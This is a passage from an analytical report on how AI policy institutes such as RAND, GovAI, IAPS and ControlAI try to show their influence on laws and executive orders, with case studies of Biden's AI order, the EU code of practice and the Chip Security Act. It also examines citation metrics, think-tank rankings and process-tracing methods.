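A third possibility is that RAND and the White House both drew on ideas in general circulation. Before Alstott spoke, Senator Mitt Romney listed several proposals he had already heard, including having experts test each new generation of AI before its release and tracking where powerful chips go. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked the Senate for a licensing agency, and Microsoft had published a plan that included identity checks on cloud customers. In July, seven AI companies promised the White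 House that they would test models before release, protect them from theft and share information about risks. White House documents therefore covered three of Alstott's subjects two months before he testified.

A better comparison would use RAND texts from before the drafting began. Alstott notes that his testimony builds on Matheny's, and Matheny (2023) testified to the same Senate committee on 8 March. A distinctive detail found in both a March text and the order can hardly have come from an autumn draft, although it could still have come from a third party. RAND's dated drafts would be better still, because anyone could compare them with the signed order and see what officials had kept.

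Politico's reporting is the stronger evidence because it describes what RAND's staff did, and the comparison of texts adds little to it. Together they make it likely that RAND influenced the details of the reporting requirements in Section 4, perhaps including the threshold. They are much weaker evidence that RAND caused Biden to issue an order or to include testing in it, since he had already obtained the companies' promises.

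### Whether the help was improper

Critics object most to the secrecy. A president can issue an executive order without the public draft and comment period that an agency's rule normally needs. RAND's staff could suggest language to the people writing the order, while a small AI company or a civil liberties group might not have known which provisions to argue against. The public learned of RAND's drafts from a reporter six weeks after the signing.

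Cruz added that RAND had a stake in the result. He cited the $16 million that Open Philanthropy gave RAND in 2023 for work on AI risks, and Matheny's seat on the trust that oversees Anthropic. He thought the order would protect established AI companies. The reporting duties were poorly suited to that, because they applied only above a threshold that no existing model had reached. Anthropic and OpenAI would have been among the first to cross it, while smaller rivals were exempt. Large companies can handle paperwork more easily, though, so Cruz's worry would have had more force if a later government had lowered the threshold.

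RAND's defence is that officials need technical help and that RAND exists to provide it. According to DailyAI, RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday told Politico that it does research and shares its expertise with policymakers. In his March testimony, Matheny said that RAND runs four research centres for the federal government. Few White House lawyers could say how many operations it takes to train a dangerous model, and a wrong number might have covered university projects or missed all the important companies. Biden's staff could also reject whatever RAND sent them, and they evidently left out several things Alstott wanted.

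This defence works well for research that an agency commissions, because the agency sets the task, pays for it and can hold RAND to the contract. It works less well if donors' money paid for the drafting. Open Philanthropy (2024) describes a gift to RAND for Matheny to spend at his discretion, which he assigned to a training programme and a fund for research that policymakers need. That is a legitimate use of a gift, but no official oversees it. So whether RAND's help was proper depends partly on who requested it and which budget covered the staff's time. Cruz asked RAND about its role and its staff's outside pay.

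Disclosure would take little effort and would answer most of the objection. The White House could have listed the outside organisations that supplied text, and RAND could have published its recommendations on the day of the signing. Critics would still have disliked the order, but they could have argued about its reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations instead of who had helped write it.

### What survived the order's revocation

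Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. This ended the federal duty to report training runs and computing clusters. An institute that counts the order as a success should count only the months it was in force, plus whatever lasted in another form.

Screening synthetic DNA remained a goal under Trump. In May 2025 he ordered his science office to revise or replace the screening framework that Biden's order had produced. Trump's order used much the same wording as Biden's, calling for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening. The phrase is distinctive enough to show that Trump's drafters worked from the earlier text. It does not appear in Alstott's testimony, so it is not evidence that he wrote that wording.

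California adopted the 10²⁶ threshold in its 2025 law on frontier models. Its legislators could read the number in the revoked federal order. If RAND did supply the number, it may prove the most durable part of RAND's contribution, but it is a small part, because the threshold determines which developers a law covers and not what they have to do.

In June 2026 Trump signed his own order on advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes some of its tasks as similar to those in Biden's order. Trump's order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. This resembles Alstott's idea of a review before deployment, but companies take part voluntarily, and officials decide which models to cover by using a classified test of hacking ability instead of counting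 operations. By 2026 models had become far better at hacking, which gave officials a strong reason, apart from Alstott's idea, to want to examine them early.

### The experts who drafted the EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots, but states many of them only in broad terms. The Act therefore required the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to arrange for a code of practice to spell out the details. Signing the code is voluntary. A company that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act, and one that doesn't sign has to show this another way.

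The AI Office invited independent experts to apply to lead the drafting. It looked for relevant expertise and a balance of countries and genders, and required candidates to have no financial interests that could affect their judgement. On 30 September 2024 it announced 13 chairs and vice-chairs for four working groups. Nearly 1,000 people from AI companies, universities, campaign groups and copyright owners took part in the opening meeting that day.

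Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy, became one of two vice-chairs of the group on how companies should govern the most serious risks internally. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired it. Christoph Winter, who directs the Institute for Law & AI, had a less visible part. In its annual report for 2025, the institute describes him as serving "in a legal advisory role" to the AI Office on the code, and says he testified to the European Parliament that year with recommendations on how to build up the office's capacity.

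The published drafts show what changed and when. The first came out on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. The final code followed on 10 July, more than two months after the Act's deadline. The most disputed change was to the list of risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess. The first two drafts included large-scale discrimination. The third moved it to a list of risks for developers to consider, and left four on the compulsory list: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The safety part also shrank, from 16 commitments in the third draft to ten in the final code.

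Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested to the Commission in March 2025. They argued that the third draft of the code had made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary, contrary to the law's intent. The final code kept the four compulsory risks but also required developers to look for others and to consider fundamental rights when doing so. Groups representing authors and publishers thought the copyright part was too weak. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two organisations that monitor lobbying, complained that separate workshops with the chairs gave developers more influence than everyone else.

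Some companies objected for opposite reasons. Meta refused to sign the code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Google signed despite having criticised the third draft. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

This public argument doesn't show how much difference Anderljung made. He shared the writing with a chair and another vice-chair, the AI Office supervised them, and hundreds of participants sent comments on each draft. If the office had not chosen him, it would have chosen another qualified expert. The code's central requirement is a written framework for managing serious risks, and 16 companies had already promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such frameworks. GovAI could credibly claim credit for a particular measure if it had proposed the measure before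 the first draft, the measure entered the text at a known date, and others in the group remembered Anderljung arguing for it. To make a similar claim, Winter's institute would have to name a legal question on which his advice changed the answer.

An outsider can nevertheless assess the two men's roles far better than those of RAND's staff. The men's appointments and titles are public. Anyone who disliked a change made in March 2025 had four months to oppose it, and the members of parliament who objected to the treatment of discrimination got part of what they wanted. Nobody outside the White House had a similar chance to object to the 10²⁶ threshold.

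### ControlAI's bills on superintelligence

ControlAI, a campaign group, openly writes laws for legislators to introduce. It wants governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that could overpower human control. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME on 8 September, Perrigo (2026) reported on bills in Britain and the United States that would do this. He wrote that ControlAI had written the British bill and "consulted on the U.S. one", as quoted in RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026).

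ControlAI published the text of the British bill on superintelligence before Parliament received it. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* states that ControlAI wrote the draft with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill on 8 September 2026. It would prohibit developing, deploying and operating superintelligent systems, let the government restrict the "precursors" needed to build them, and commit Britain to seeking an international ban.

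Sobel's bill defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Someone would therefore have to judge what a system could do to the state. The legislators who passed the EU's AI Act and the drafters of Biden's order largely avoided that problem by counting computing operations, which a company can do before it trains a model.

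There is little doubt that ControlAI wrote the British bill, but the bill has so far changed no law. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Bills from individual MPs seldom pass without government support, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often introduce them to draw attention to an issue. ControlAI can reasonably claim that it gave Parliament a detailed option it would otherwise have lacked. It is harder to judge how many of the signatures ControlAI can take credit for, because they came just after the summer's hacking incidents and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

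ControlAI also worked with Sobel on an amendment to a government bill on cybersecurity. The amendment would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an emergency, and more than ten MPs from several parties supported it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. An amendment to a bill that the government wants to pass has a better chance of becoming law than a private member's bill, which usually fails, but it requires the government's agreement. Ministers rejected the idea of a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

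The claim about the American bill is weaker, and critics soon exaggerated it. RedState reproduces a post in which the journalist Sayer Ji wrote that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill "was drafted in London" and that ControlAI had admitted this to TIME. According to the quotation Ji relied on, ControlAI wrote the British bill but only consulted on Sanders's.

The known contents of the two American texts also count against Ji. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, says his group had shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties. That draft would ban superintelligence and let other AI development continue. Sanders's bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to the press statement that RedState quotes. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*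 (Barrett, 2026) reports that the bill included a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence by the time he unveiled it on 23 September. Both texts contain the ban and a call for an international agreement, and ControlAI may well have influenced those parts of Sanders's bill. The pause goes against what Miotti says he wanted, so it more likely came from Sanders, his co-sponsor Greg Casar or another adviser.

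Sobel's bill is due for its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on 13 November 2026. If the government later introduces its own law, anyone can compare it with ControlAI's published draft. A matching definition of superintelligence would suggest that the government had drawn on that draft, since few other drafters would choose the same five verbs.

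## What citations, meetings and self-reported results show

Few institutes can publish a bill, as ControlAI did, and see whether a government copies its wording. Most instead give their funders indicators, which are things they can count and present as signs of influence. The usual indicators all measure something, but an institute could raise any of them without changing a government decision.

| Indicator | What it measures | How it can mislead | How to raise it without more influence |
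|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | How much the institute writes | Perhaps no official has read any of it | Publish one project as a paper, a brief and an article |
| Downloads | How often a person or program fetched a file | Students and search robots count as much as officials | Send the link to a bigger mailing list |
| Media mentions | How useful journalists find the staff | Journalists want quick answers and clear opinions | Comment on more subjects |
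| Meetings | Access | The official may have agreed already, or had no power to act | Hold three short meetings in place of one long one |
| Testimony | Whether a committee wanted to hear the witness | Committees often invite people who agree with them | Offer witnesses to sympathetic members |
| Citations in government documents | Whether an author thought the work worth naming | The author may have added it after deciding | Cite the institute's own reports in testimony |
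| Reputation rankings | How well known the institute is among the voters | The voters may not have read its research | Ask friends to vote |
| Statements by officials | Willingness to give credit in public | Officials can be polite, or want to borrow an expert's prestige | Request a quotation for the annual report |

### Visibility and influence

GovAI lists 28 papers and eight other outputs for 2025. Its study of how countries could share the benefits of AI appears twice, as a paper and as a shorter commentary. One of the 28 papers has 44 authors, so GovAI did only part of the work. Neither practice is improper, and GovAI names the authors, but a funder could not fairly compare its 36 entries with the eight major reports that IAPS counted for the same year.

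Political scientists have paid more attention to press coverage and testimony, partly because newspapers and transcripts are easy to search. Andrew Rich and Kent Weaver studied 51 American think tanks to learn why the media notice some more than others. Most remained largely hidden from the public despite "often frantic efforts at self-promotion", according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Wonk If You Love Policy*. Rich (2001) also examined how often 66 think tanks appeared in congressional testimony and three national newspapers in the early 1990s. Earlier scholars had mostly treated experts as neutral figures whom Congress and journalists called on when it suited them. Rich wanted to know whether the experts' own efforts mattered too.

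Rich then wrote a book based on 135 interviews, a survey of congressional staff and journalists, and case studies. In an endorsement on the publisher's page, Weaver says the book shows that experts' influence on policy is "severely constrained", and that think tanks often lose credibility when they try to make their ideas more timely and visible. If so, a rise in press mentions could be a bad sign, because an aide who sees a researcher comment on every AI story may trust her less on the subject she knows well.

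Donald Abelson, a Canadian political scientist, also found that think tanks had less influence than their press coverage suggested, although their directors credited them with a lot, according to an announcement by Western University, where he worked. His book *Do Think Tanks Matter* points out that think tanks concentrate on different stages of policymaking, which affects how to interpret their media citations and testimony. An institute that wants to put AI and jobs on the agenda needs press coverage, but one that helps an agency word a licensing rule may prefer to avoid it, so a low media count is a poor measure of that institute's work.

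Press coverage and attention from Congress also have partly different causes. *Uncovering the veil of policy expertise* (Bechara, Bottom and Jang, 2016) found that think tanks aligned with advocacy were much more visible on Fox News, and that ties to the media and universities predicted media visibility. These patterns were weaker for mentions in Congress. IAPS's press coverage is therefore a poor guide to how often legislators discuss its work.

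### Meetings, testimony and praise

Outsiders can seldom check how many meetings a think tank has had with policymakers. British departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, but these leave out meetings with the junior officials who often write the first draft of a policy. Members of the US Congress do not have to publish their diaries.

Researchers like to use testimony because it is public. Bland, in *Predators and Principles*, uses requests to testify before congressional committees to identify the most influential think tanks. *Getting the message across*, in the journal *Public Choice*, compares think tanks' influence using citations in floor speeches and committee testimony. These measures are practical because nobody has a complete record of whose advice legislators took. But a request to testify shows access rather than influence, and it depends on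 what else is happening in Congress. LegBranch's *A polarized Congress relies more on party-aligned think tanks* reports that committees call think tank witnesses more often on issues where the parties disagree more. If Republicans and Democrats come to disagree more about AI, think tanks could testify more often even while persuading fewer people.

An official's statement is stronger evidence of a think tank's influence if it is unprompted and if it names a provision. Alan Estevez volunteered the story of his call to a CNAS researcher but didn't link it to any provision of the chip rule. Officials who thank an institute for its "invaluable contribution" at a reception give a funder even weaker evidence.

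### How Overton counts citations

A citation in a government document looks like better evidence, because somebody chose to name the source. Overton, a database launched in 2019, counts such citations automatically. It gathers policy documents publicly available online, and its software searches each one for text that looks like a reference, then picks out details such as the title and year (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*). It looks for scholarly works in Crossref, a registry of the permanent identifiers (DOIs) that publishers give to articles, and for reports by governments and think tanks in its own index.

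Overton defines a policy document as one written mainly for or by policymakers, so think tank reports count too. Of the 17.5 million documents that Murat and colleagues examined, 85.7% came from governments and only 6.0% from think tanks. But 38.0% of the think tank documents cited another policy document, compared with 7.4% of the government ones. Think tanks therefore wrote more than a fifth of the documents that cite another policy document. If a think tank announces 50 "policy citations", many of them may come from other think tanks, so a funder should ask how many came from governments.

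A lack of citations proves little. In the same figures, more than nine in ten government documents cite no other policy document that Overton could detect, so officials may use an institute's work for years without citing it.

Some of the gaps are technical. Overton's *Using policy related metrics responsibly in research assessment* warns that the company's software misses references to books without a DOI and sometimes picks the wrong article when two have similar titles. An author who uses a middle initial on only some papers appears as two people. A search for a university leaves out any department that has its own entry, which could matter for a centre like CSET. Searching the text for an institute's name finds some of what is missed. The United Nations University's *Tracking research policy impact* reports that this method could trace even those of its institutes that have no identifier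 in research databases, though the university treats a mention as a weaker signal than a citation.

Overton and similar software cannot track private briefings, draft bills or classified options papers, because governments do not publish them. They also cannot trace a paragraph to its source if an aide copied it without naming the author. Overton would miss RAND's written drafts for Biden's executive order, because such orders have no reference lists, and everything Saif Khan wrote for the National Security Council. These are among the most likely cases of influence by an AI policy institute.

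Citations also take time to appear. In *Science cited in policy documents*, Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024) found that policy documents had cited only 3.9% of more than 18 million scholarly publications from 2010 to 2019, and that new publications were not cited immediately. An annual review written in January will therefore show few citations of the previous year's papers, even those that are later cited often.

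Overton advises its users to focus on finding individual cases worth a closer look. It also knows that its customers need the data to show their impact to funders and others. Higher Ed Dive's *From policy citations to proof of impact* (2025), a press release, promotes a guide to turning citations into "stories that resonate with funders, donors, and policymakers".

### Who cites whom in Washington

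Nobody seems to have published a study of citations in AI policy documents. The closest, *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026), uses Overton's data on about 2 million American documents of all kinds from 1998 to 2021. When government bodies cited a policy document that drew on science, it most often came from a think tank, whereas the cited documents that did not draw on science mostly came from other government bodies. This supports think tanks' general claim that governments rely on them for technical knowledge, though the data end before ChatGPT made AI a regular subject of legislation.

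Kim and colleagues also found that congressional committees cited left-leaning think tanks more under Democratic majorities and right-leaning ones more under Republican majorities. An institute's citations could therefore jump after an election even if its work had not changed.

Kim and colleagues measured a think tank's "influence" by counting how often other think tanks cited it. One version gave more weight to citations from think tanks that were central to the network. This measures a think tank's standing among its peers, and the result depends heavily on whether it has allies that cite it. Left-leaning think tanks cited one another about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, and right-leaning think tanks cited their own side more than twice as often as the other. Several AI institutes share a funder and have staff on one another's boards, so they could score well on this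 measure just by citing each other.

Two members of the same team had already compared the scientific research that the parties cite. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, by Furnas, LaPira and Wang, published in *Science* in April 2025, covers 49,345 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. The scientific references in both sets were matched to a large database of scholarly publications. The share of documents that cited any science rose from less than 20% in 1995 to more than 35% in 2020. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones.

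Democrats and Republicans might sit on committees that cover different subjects, so Furnas and colleagues followed committees whose controlling party changed. After a switch from Republican to Democratic control, a committee cited science 196 more times on average in the next two-year Congress. They found no such change in the Congresses before the switch, so an existing trend is a less likely explanation.

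The parties also cited different papers. Only 5 to 6% of the cited papers appeared on both sides. Furnas and colleagues estimated that 12 to 13% would if party made no difference, based on shuffling the citations at random while keeping each paper's and each party's total the same. A paper cited only once cannot be shared, but the gap remained among papers with at least two citations. In Congress, both parties had cited 31.1% of these papers, against an expected 58.7%. For think tanks, the shared portion was 20.5%, against an expected 50.6%. Of the 62 papers cited in two documents on the minimum wage, one by the Urban Institute on the left and one by the Employment Policies Institute on the right, only one appeared in both.

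Trust may be part of the reason. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 congressional aides, officials, lobbyists and other people close to policy. Among the Democrats, 96.0% at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 63.7% of the Republicans. Adding more scholarly references to an AI institute's brief may therefore impress some offices more than others.

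Furnas and colleagues say that future research will have to separate citations that informed a position from those that only defended one. The committee documents they studied include witnesses' prepared statements, so a "citation by Congress" may be a footnote that a think tank's own researcher wrote. If a CSET researcher drew on her own report before a congressional committee, as Dohmen did before the U.S.-China commission, a database could record it as Congress citing CSET. An evaluator has to check in each document who wrote the passage. Comparisons are also fairer between institutes of similar outlook under the same majority, since the majority affects whom committees cite.

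### The University of Pennsylvania's rankings

The best-known ranking of think tanks was the Global Go To Think Tank Index, which James McGann ran at the University of Pennsylvania. GIJN's *Think Tanks*, an article by the journalist Ilya Lozovsky reprinted from Foreign Policy, describes how McGann's team compiled the 2014 edition. The team invited thousands of journalists, policymakers and think tanks to nominate candidates, then asked the participants to rank those that made the list. The index came with 28 criteria, which participants were free to ignore. Smaller panels of experts then revised the result, but McGann did not reveal who the experts were or how he chose them.

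Lozovsky mainly complained that the ranking did not test whether a think tank's research was honest. In September 2014 the New York Times had reported that several Washington think tanks took money from foreign governments that wanted to advance their interests there. Brookings, one of the think tanks the newspaper criticised, still came first among American think tanks in the ranking. McGann called the investigation a "witch hunt" without evidence that the money had compromised anyone. He pointed out that his criteria included independence and the quality of research, and promised to measure integrity more fully in future. His reply does not meet the objection, because listing a criterion does not help if nobody has to apply it or show how they did.

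Think tanks also voted, and On Think Tanks, a website about the sector, described repeated emails reminding their staff to submit nominations. This kind of vote favors large institutes with many partners, while a specialist one that mainly advises a few people in the Commerce Department could do excellent work and never be nominated. On Think Tanks drew attention to an alternative proposed by David Roodman and Julia Clark of the Center for Global Development.

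### Two annual reviews, claim by claim

GovAI and IAPS published reviews of their work in 2025. The table sorts the claims in IAPS's list of highlights and GovAI's chapter on policy engagement, including its list of publications. It leaves out recruitment, training, advice to companies and general statements such as "our most active year". A claim counts as confirmable if an outsider could establish all of it from public records.

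| Type of claim | IAPS: claims | IAPS: confirmable | GovAI: claims | GovAI: confirmable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 7 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Access | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Influence | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 5 | 13 | 3 |

An outsider could confirm eight of the 25 claims, seven of them about activity. Another reader might divide the claims differently or count more sources as public records, but would struggle to confirm any of the four claims of influence, because the public record shows only that texts are similar.

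Five of IAPS's activities should be easy to confirm. It analysed the AI Action Plan, held a panel on it the next day, took part in international conferences and co-wrote international reports, and its chief strategy officer appeared on The Daily Show. Its two totals are harder to confirm. IAPS claims eight major reports but doesn't define "major", and it describes its research in seven bullet points, one of which covers two pieces of work. It also claims over 40 media features and names four outlets as examples, but the total depends heavily on whether a single quoted sentence counts as a feature. IAPS makes one claim of access, that it gave more briefings and held more meetings in Washington, but provides no figure for it.

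GovAI's publications and the survey on AI risk thresholds that it ran with the OECD are public, and the EU's AI Office announced Markus Anderljung's appointment to help draft the code of practice. Most of the other claims concern private contact, such as talks with American policymakers about data centres or with the hosts of the 2026 summit in India. GovAI names the other party in four more claims, so a funder could probably check them by phoning the British Foreign Policy Group, the European Commission's research centre, the OECD and the minister who spoke at GovAI's office. IAPS could make its briefings as easy to check by naming the offices that consent.

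Even simple counts need checking. In GovAI's report, the director writes that 74 people took part in its fellowship in 2025, while the chapter on training gives 81. The report's percentages fit 81 better. It calls the total a 125% increase, which is exactly right for 81 if there were 36 fellows in 2024. It also says that about 100 fellows in 2026 would be nearly 25% more, and 100 is about 23% more than 81 but 35% more than 74. Perhaps the director used an earlier count or left out people who did not finish. The difference is under 10% and probably innocent, but readers can notice it only because GovAI published both numbers.

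GovAI also reports that 90% of respondents would strongly recommend its part-time policy course, which 16 people completed. Since 90% of 16 is not a whole number, either GovAI rounded the figure or some participants did not answer. A funder might reasonably use the figure to decide whether to run the course again, but it does not measure what participants later did in their jobs.

### Why failures are missing

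Neither review mentions a recommendation that officials rejected. Both tell readers how to donate, and an institute that admitted its failures would look worse than one that had more but did not report them. An institute often does not know whether a recommendation has failed, because officials seldom explain why they ignored a report, and a proposal that nobody adopted this year may still succeed in three years. When an institute does know, publishing the rejection could embarrass the official who said no and lose the institute its next meeting.

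Readers cannot interpret a think tank's successes unless they also know its failures. Suppose an institute makes 40 recommendations in a year, and governments would have adopted one in ten of them anyway. Governments will adopt four even if no official reads the institute's work, and a review that lists only those four will look impressive. A funder could ask for the full list of 40 at the start of the year and go through it with the institute at the end, keeping it private to protect the officials involved. The institute would also need some assurance that it will not lose the grant for reporting its failures honestly.

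Indicators remain useful if the claim is modest enough.

| Claim | Indicators that suit it | Indicators that do not |
|---|---|---|
| The institute does good research | Publications, judged by an independent expert who reads them | Downloads, rankings |
| It drew attention to a problem | Press coverage and hearings, with dates before and after its work | Total media mentions |
| Officials want its advice | Requests for follow-up work, testimony, meetings with named offices | Attendance at its events |
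| Officials used its research | Citations written by officials and read in context; an unprompted statement that names a provision | Citations by other think tanks |
| It changed a decision | None alone; dated drafts and the accounts of the people who wrote them | Any total |

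## Tracing one decision step by step: location checks on AI chips

Outsiders rarely get the full set of drafts and drafters' accounts that would prove a claim of influence. They usually have a few versions of the text, press releases from people who want credit, and a rough timeline. Process tracing is a method for judging a causal claim about a single case from such incomplete material. The evaluator lists the rival explanations and considers how likely each piece of evidence would be under each one.

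The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require some way of checking that advanced AI chips sold abroad have stayed out of China and other restricted countries. IAPS claims that the bill incorporated its research on location verification. The bill is a good case for practising how to trace influence because several versions are public, so readers can see roughly when an idea entered the text. It was also close to becoming law by early December 2026, and few proposals from AI policy institutes get that far.

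### Four tests and some arithmetic

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted evidence by whether it would have to exist if the claim were true, and whether it could easily exist if the claim were false. The four combinations of answers give four tests, and evaluators still use his names for them.

| Test | If the evidence turns up | If it does not | Example for IAPS's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
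| Hoop | The claim survives but is hardly stronger | The claim fails | IAPS had done the research before the sponsors wrote the text |
| Smoking gun | The claim is nearly proved | The claim is a little weaker | A Senate aide's dated draft with a clause pasted in from an IAPS email |
| Straw in the wind | The claim is a little stronger | The claim is a little weaker | The bill and IAPS's paper share a common phrase |
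| Doubly decisive | The claim is nearly proved and its rivals fail | The claim nearly fails | A complete file that shows who proposed each change |

Real evidence seldom fits one row exactly, so it helps to use probabilities. The figures in this example are invented. An evaluator starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that an institute's research shaped a bill, perhaps because about three in ten similar claims have held up before. She then finds that the bill and the institute's paper share some wording. She expects shared wording in 80% of cases where the claim is true and in 50% of cases where it is false, since people who work on the same subject use the same words.

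Of 1,000 such claims, 300 would be true, and 240 of those would have shared wording. The other 700 would be false, and 350 of those would also have shared wording. So 240 of the 590 claims with shared wording would be true, and her belief rises from 30% to 41%.

Suppose she then finds a staff member's dated draft with the institute's text in it. She would expect to find one in 30% of true cases, because most drafts stay private, and in 2% of false ones. Out of 1,000 such claims, that gives 90 true ones and 14 false ones, so her belief that the claim is true rises from 30% to 87%. Even if the claim is true, a draft is much less likely to turn up than shared wording. But it is stronger evidence, because it is 15 times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false, while shared wording is only 1.6 times as likely.

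If she looks for a draft and finds none, her belief falls only to 23%, and only if she searched places where a draft could have been. If a draft would be in a senator's private files, finding nothing on an institute's website should not change her belief at all.

An evaluator can easily misuse this arithmetic by counting one fact several times. Three shared phrases that each multiply the odds by 1.6 would raise the evaluator's probability from 30% to 64% if they were independent. But if all three appear in the same clause, a drafter probably took them from one place, and together they count for little more than one. Writing down the probabilities before looking at the evidence also helps, because a person who already believes the claim will find every match striking.

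### How a chip can show where it is

The export controls of October 2022 created a market for smuggled chips, and officials had no reliable way to find out where a chip went after its sale. In 2024, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, compared three ways to locate a chip. A chip could report its position by GPS, which is accurate to a few metres in good conditions. But GPS works badly inside data centres, and equipment costing about $200 can fake the signal. A chip could also detect nearby phone masts and wifi routers, but that would probably require an antenna, and those signals are also easy to manipulate.

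Brass and Aarne preferred the third method, which measures delay. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a short message, or "ping", and the chip replies, proving its identity with a cryptographic key. No message travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets its answer after four milliseconds, the message took about two milliseconds each way and the chip is at most 400 kilometres away, which rules out China. A smuggler can delay the answer, but that only makes the chip look further from where it should be.

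This method locates a chip to within 10 to 1,000 kilometres, which is often precise enough to identify the country. Brass and Aarne thought that software alone could locate existing chips this way, and that a system to catch smuggling would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They admitted that a well-equipped adversary could use private fibre lines to answer faster than the system allows for. Their cost estimate may also have been too low. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, published in September 2025, cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

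Much of the proposal predated the paper. Brass and Aarne credited the idea of a central chip registry to two 2023 papers, one by Shavit and one by Baker. They referred readers to *Secure, Governable Chips*, a CNAS report from January 2024, for a discussion of location verification and "operating licenses". Aarne had also co-written that report, with Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. Fist and two other colleagues returned to the subject in a second CNAS report in December 2024.

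### From the papers to the defence bill

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Shavit and Baker separately suggest a registry of AI chips |
| 8 January 2024 | CNAS publishes *Secure, Governable Chips* |
| 2024 | IAPS publishes its paper on location verification |
| 11 December 2024 | CNAS publishes a primer on technology to secure the chip supply chain |
| January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model, and Congress asks which chips it used |
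| 8 May 2025 | Senator Tom Cotton introduces the Chip Security Act |
| 15 May 2025 | Eight House members introduce their version |
| July 2025 | Industry groups object, a revised House draft appears, and the White House publishes its AI Action Plan |
| 26 March 2026 | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approves a substitute text by 42 votes to 0 |
| 28 June 2026 | Representative Bill Huizenga drafts a version for the House defence bill |
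| 15 July 2026 | A news report places the bill in a package of changes to the Senate defence bill |
| 3 December 2026 | The last committee chairman whose consent was needed agrees to include it in the final defence bill |

The annual defence bill matters because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, while most separate bills never become law. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, a news story reproduced by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that the Senate's package would contain three chip measures, including this one. The House then passed a defence bill without comparable provisions, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The two chambers therefore had to settle the matter in negotiations.

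Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave his approval on Thursday 3 December. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the three measures had changed little. The negotiators had not yet released the final text, which both chambers still had to pass and the president had to sign.

The dates rule out some explanations of the bill's original text. The AI Action Plan came out two months after Cotton introduced the bill, so it cannot have inspired the text, although Republican sponsors later presented the bill as a way to carry out the plan. The text also predates the push in November 2026, when reports about Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore customer suspected of smuggling, led members of both parties to demand tougher controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau,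 Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scandal added to the pressure. The scandal may well have kept the bill in the final package. Inclusion in the Senate's July package did not guarantee passage, since Nvidia and the White House had managed to get another chip measure removed from the defence bill in 2025.

### The AI Action Plan

IAPS separately claims that its recommendations are reflected in the AI Action Plan's passage on location verification. As Transformer quotes it, the plan tells the government to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features on advanced AI compute". This fits Brass and Aarne's finding that existing chips already had most of what the method needed.

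By July 2025, though, the plan's drafters could have found the idea in two bills before Congress, one of them from the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Both bills use the phrase "location verification" in their main clause. An IAPS recommendation from before May 2025 would be better evidence of influence than a later one, because the drafters had fewer other places to get the idea. The plan is weaker than the bills, since an agency can "explore" a technology without requiring anyone to use it.

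### What the bill and the paper share

IAPS passes the hoop test on dates because its 2024 paper came before the May 2025 bill. CNAS, Shavit and Baker also pass it.

The next step is to compare the paper with two early versions of the bill: the US Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Cotton introduced it, and the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from two months later.

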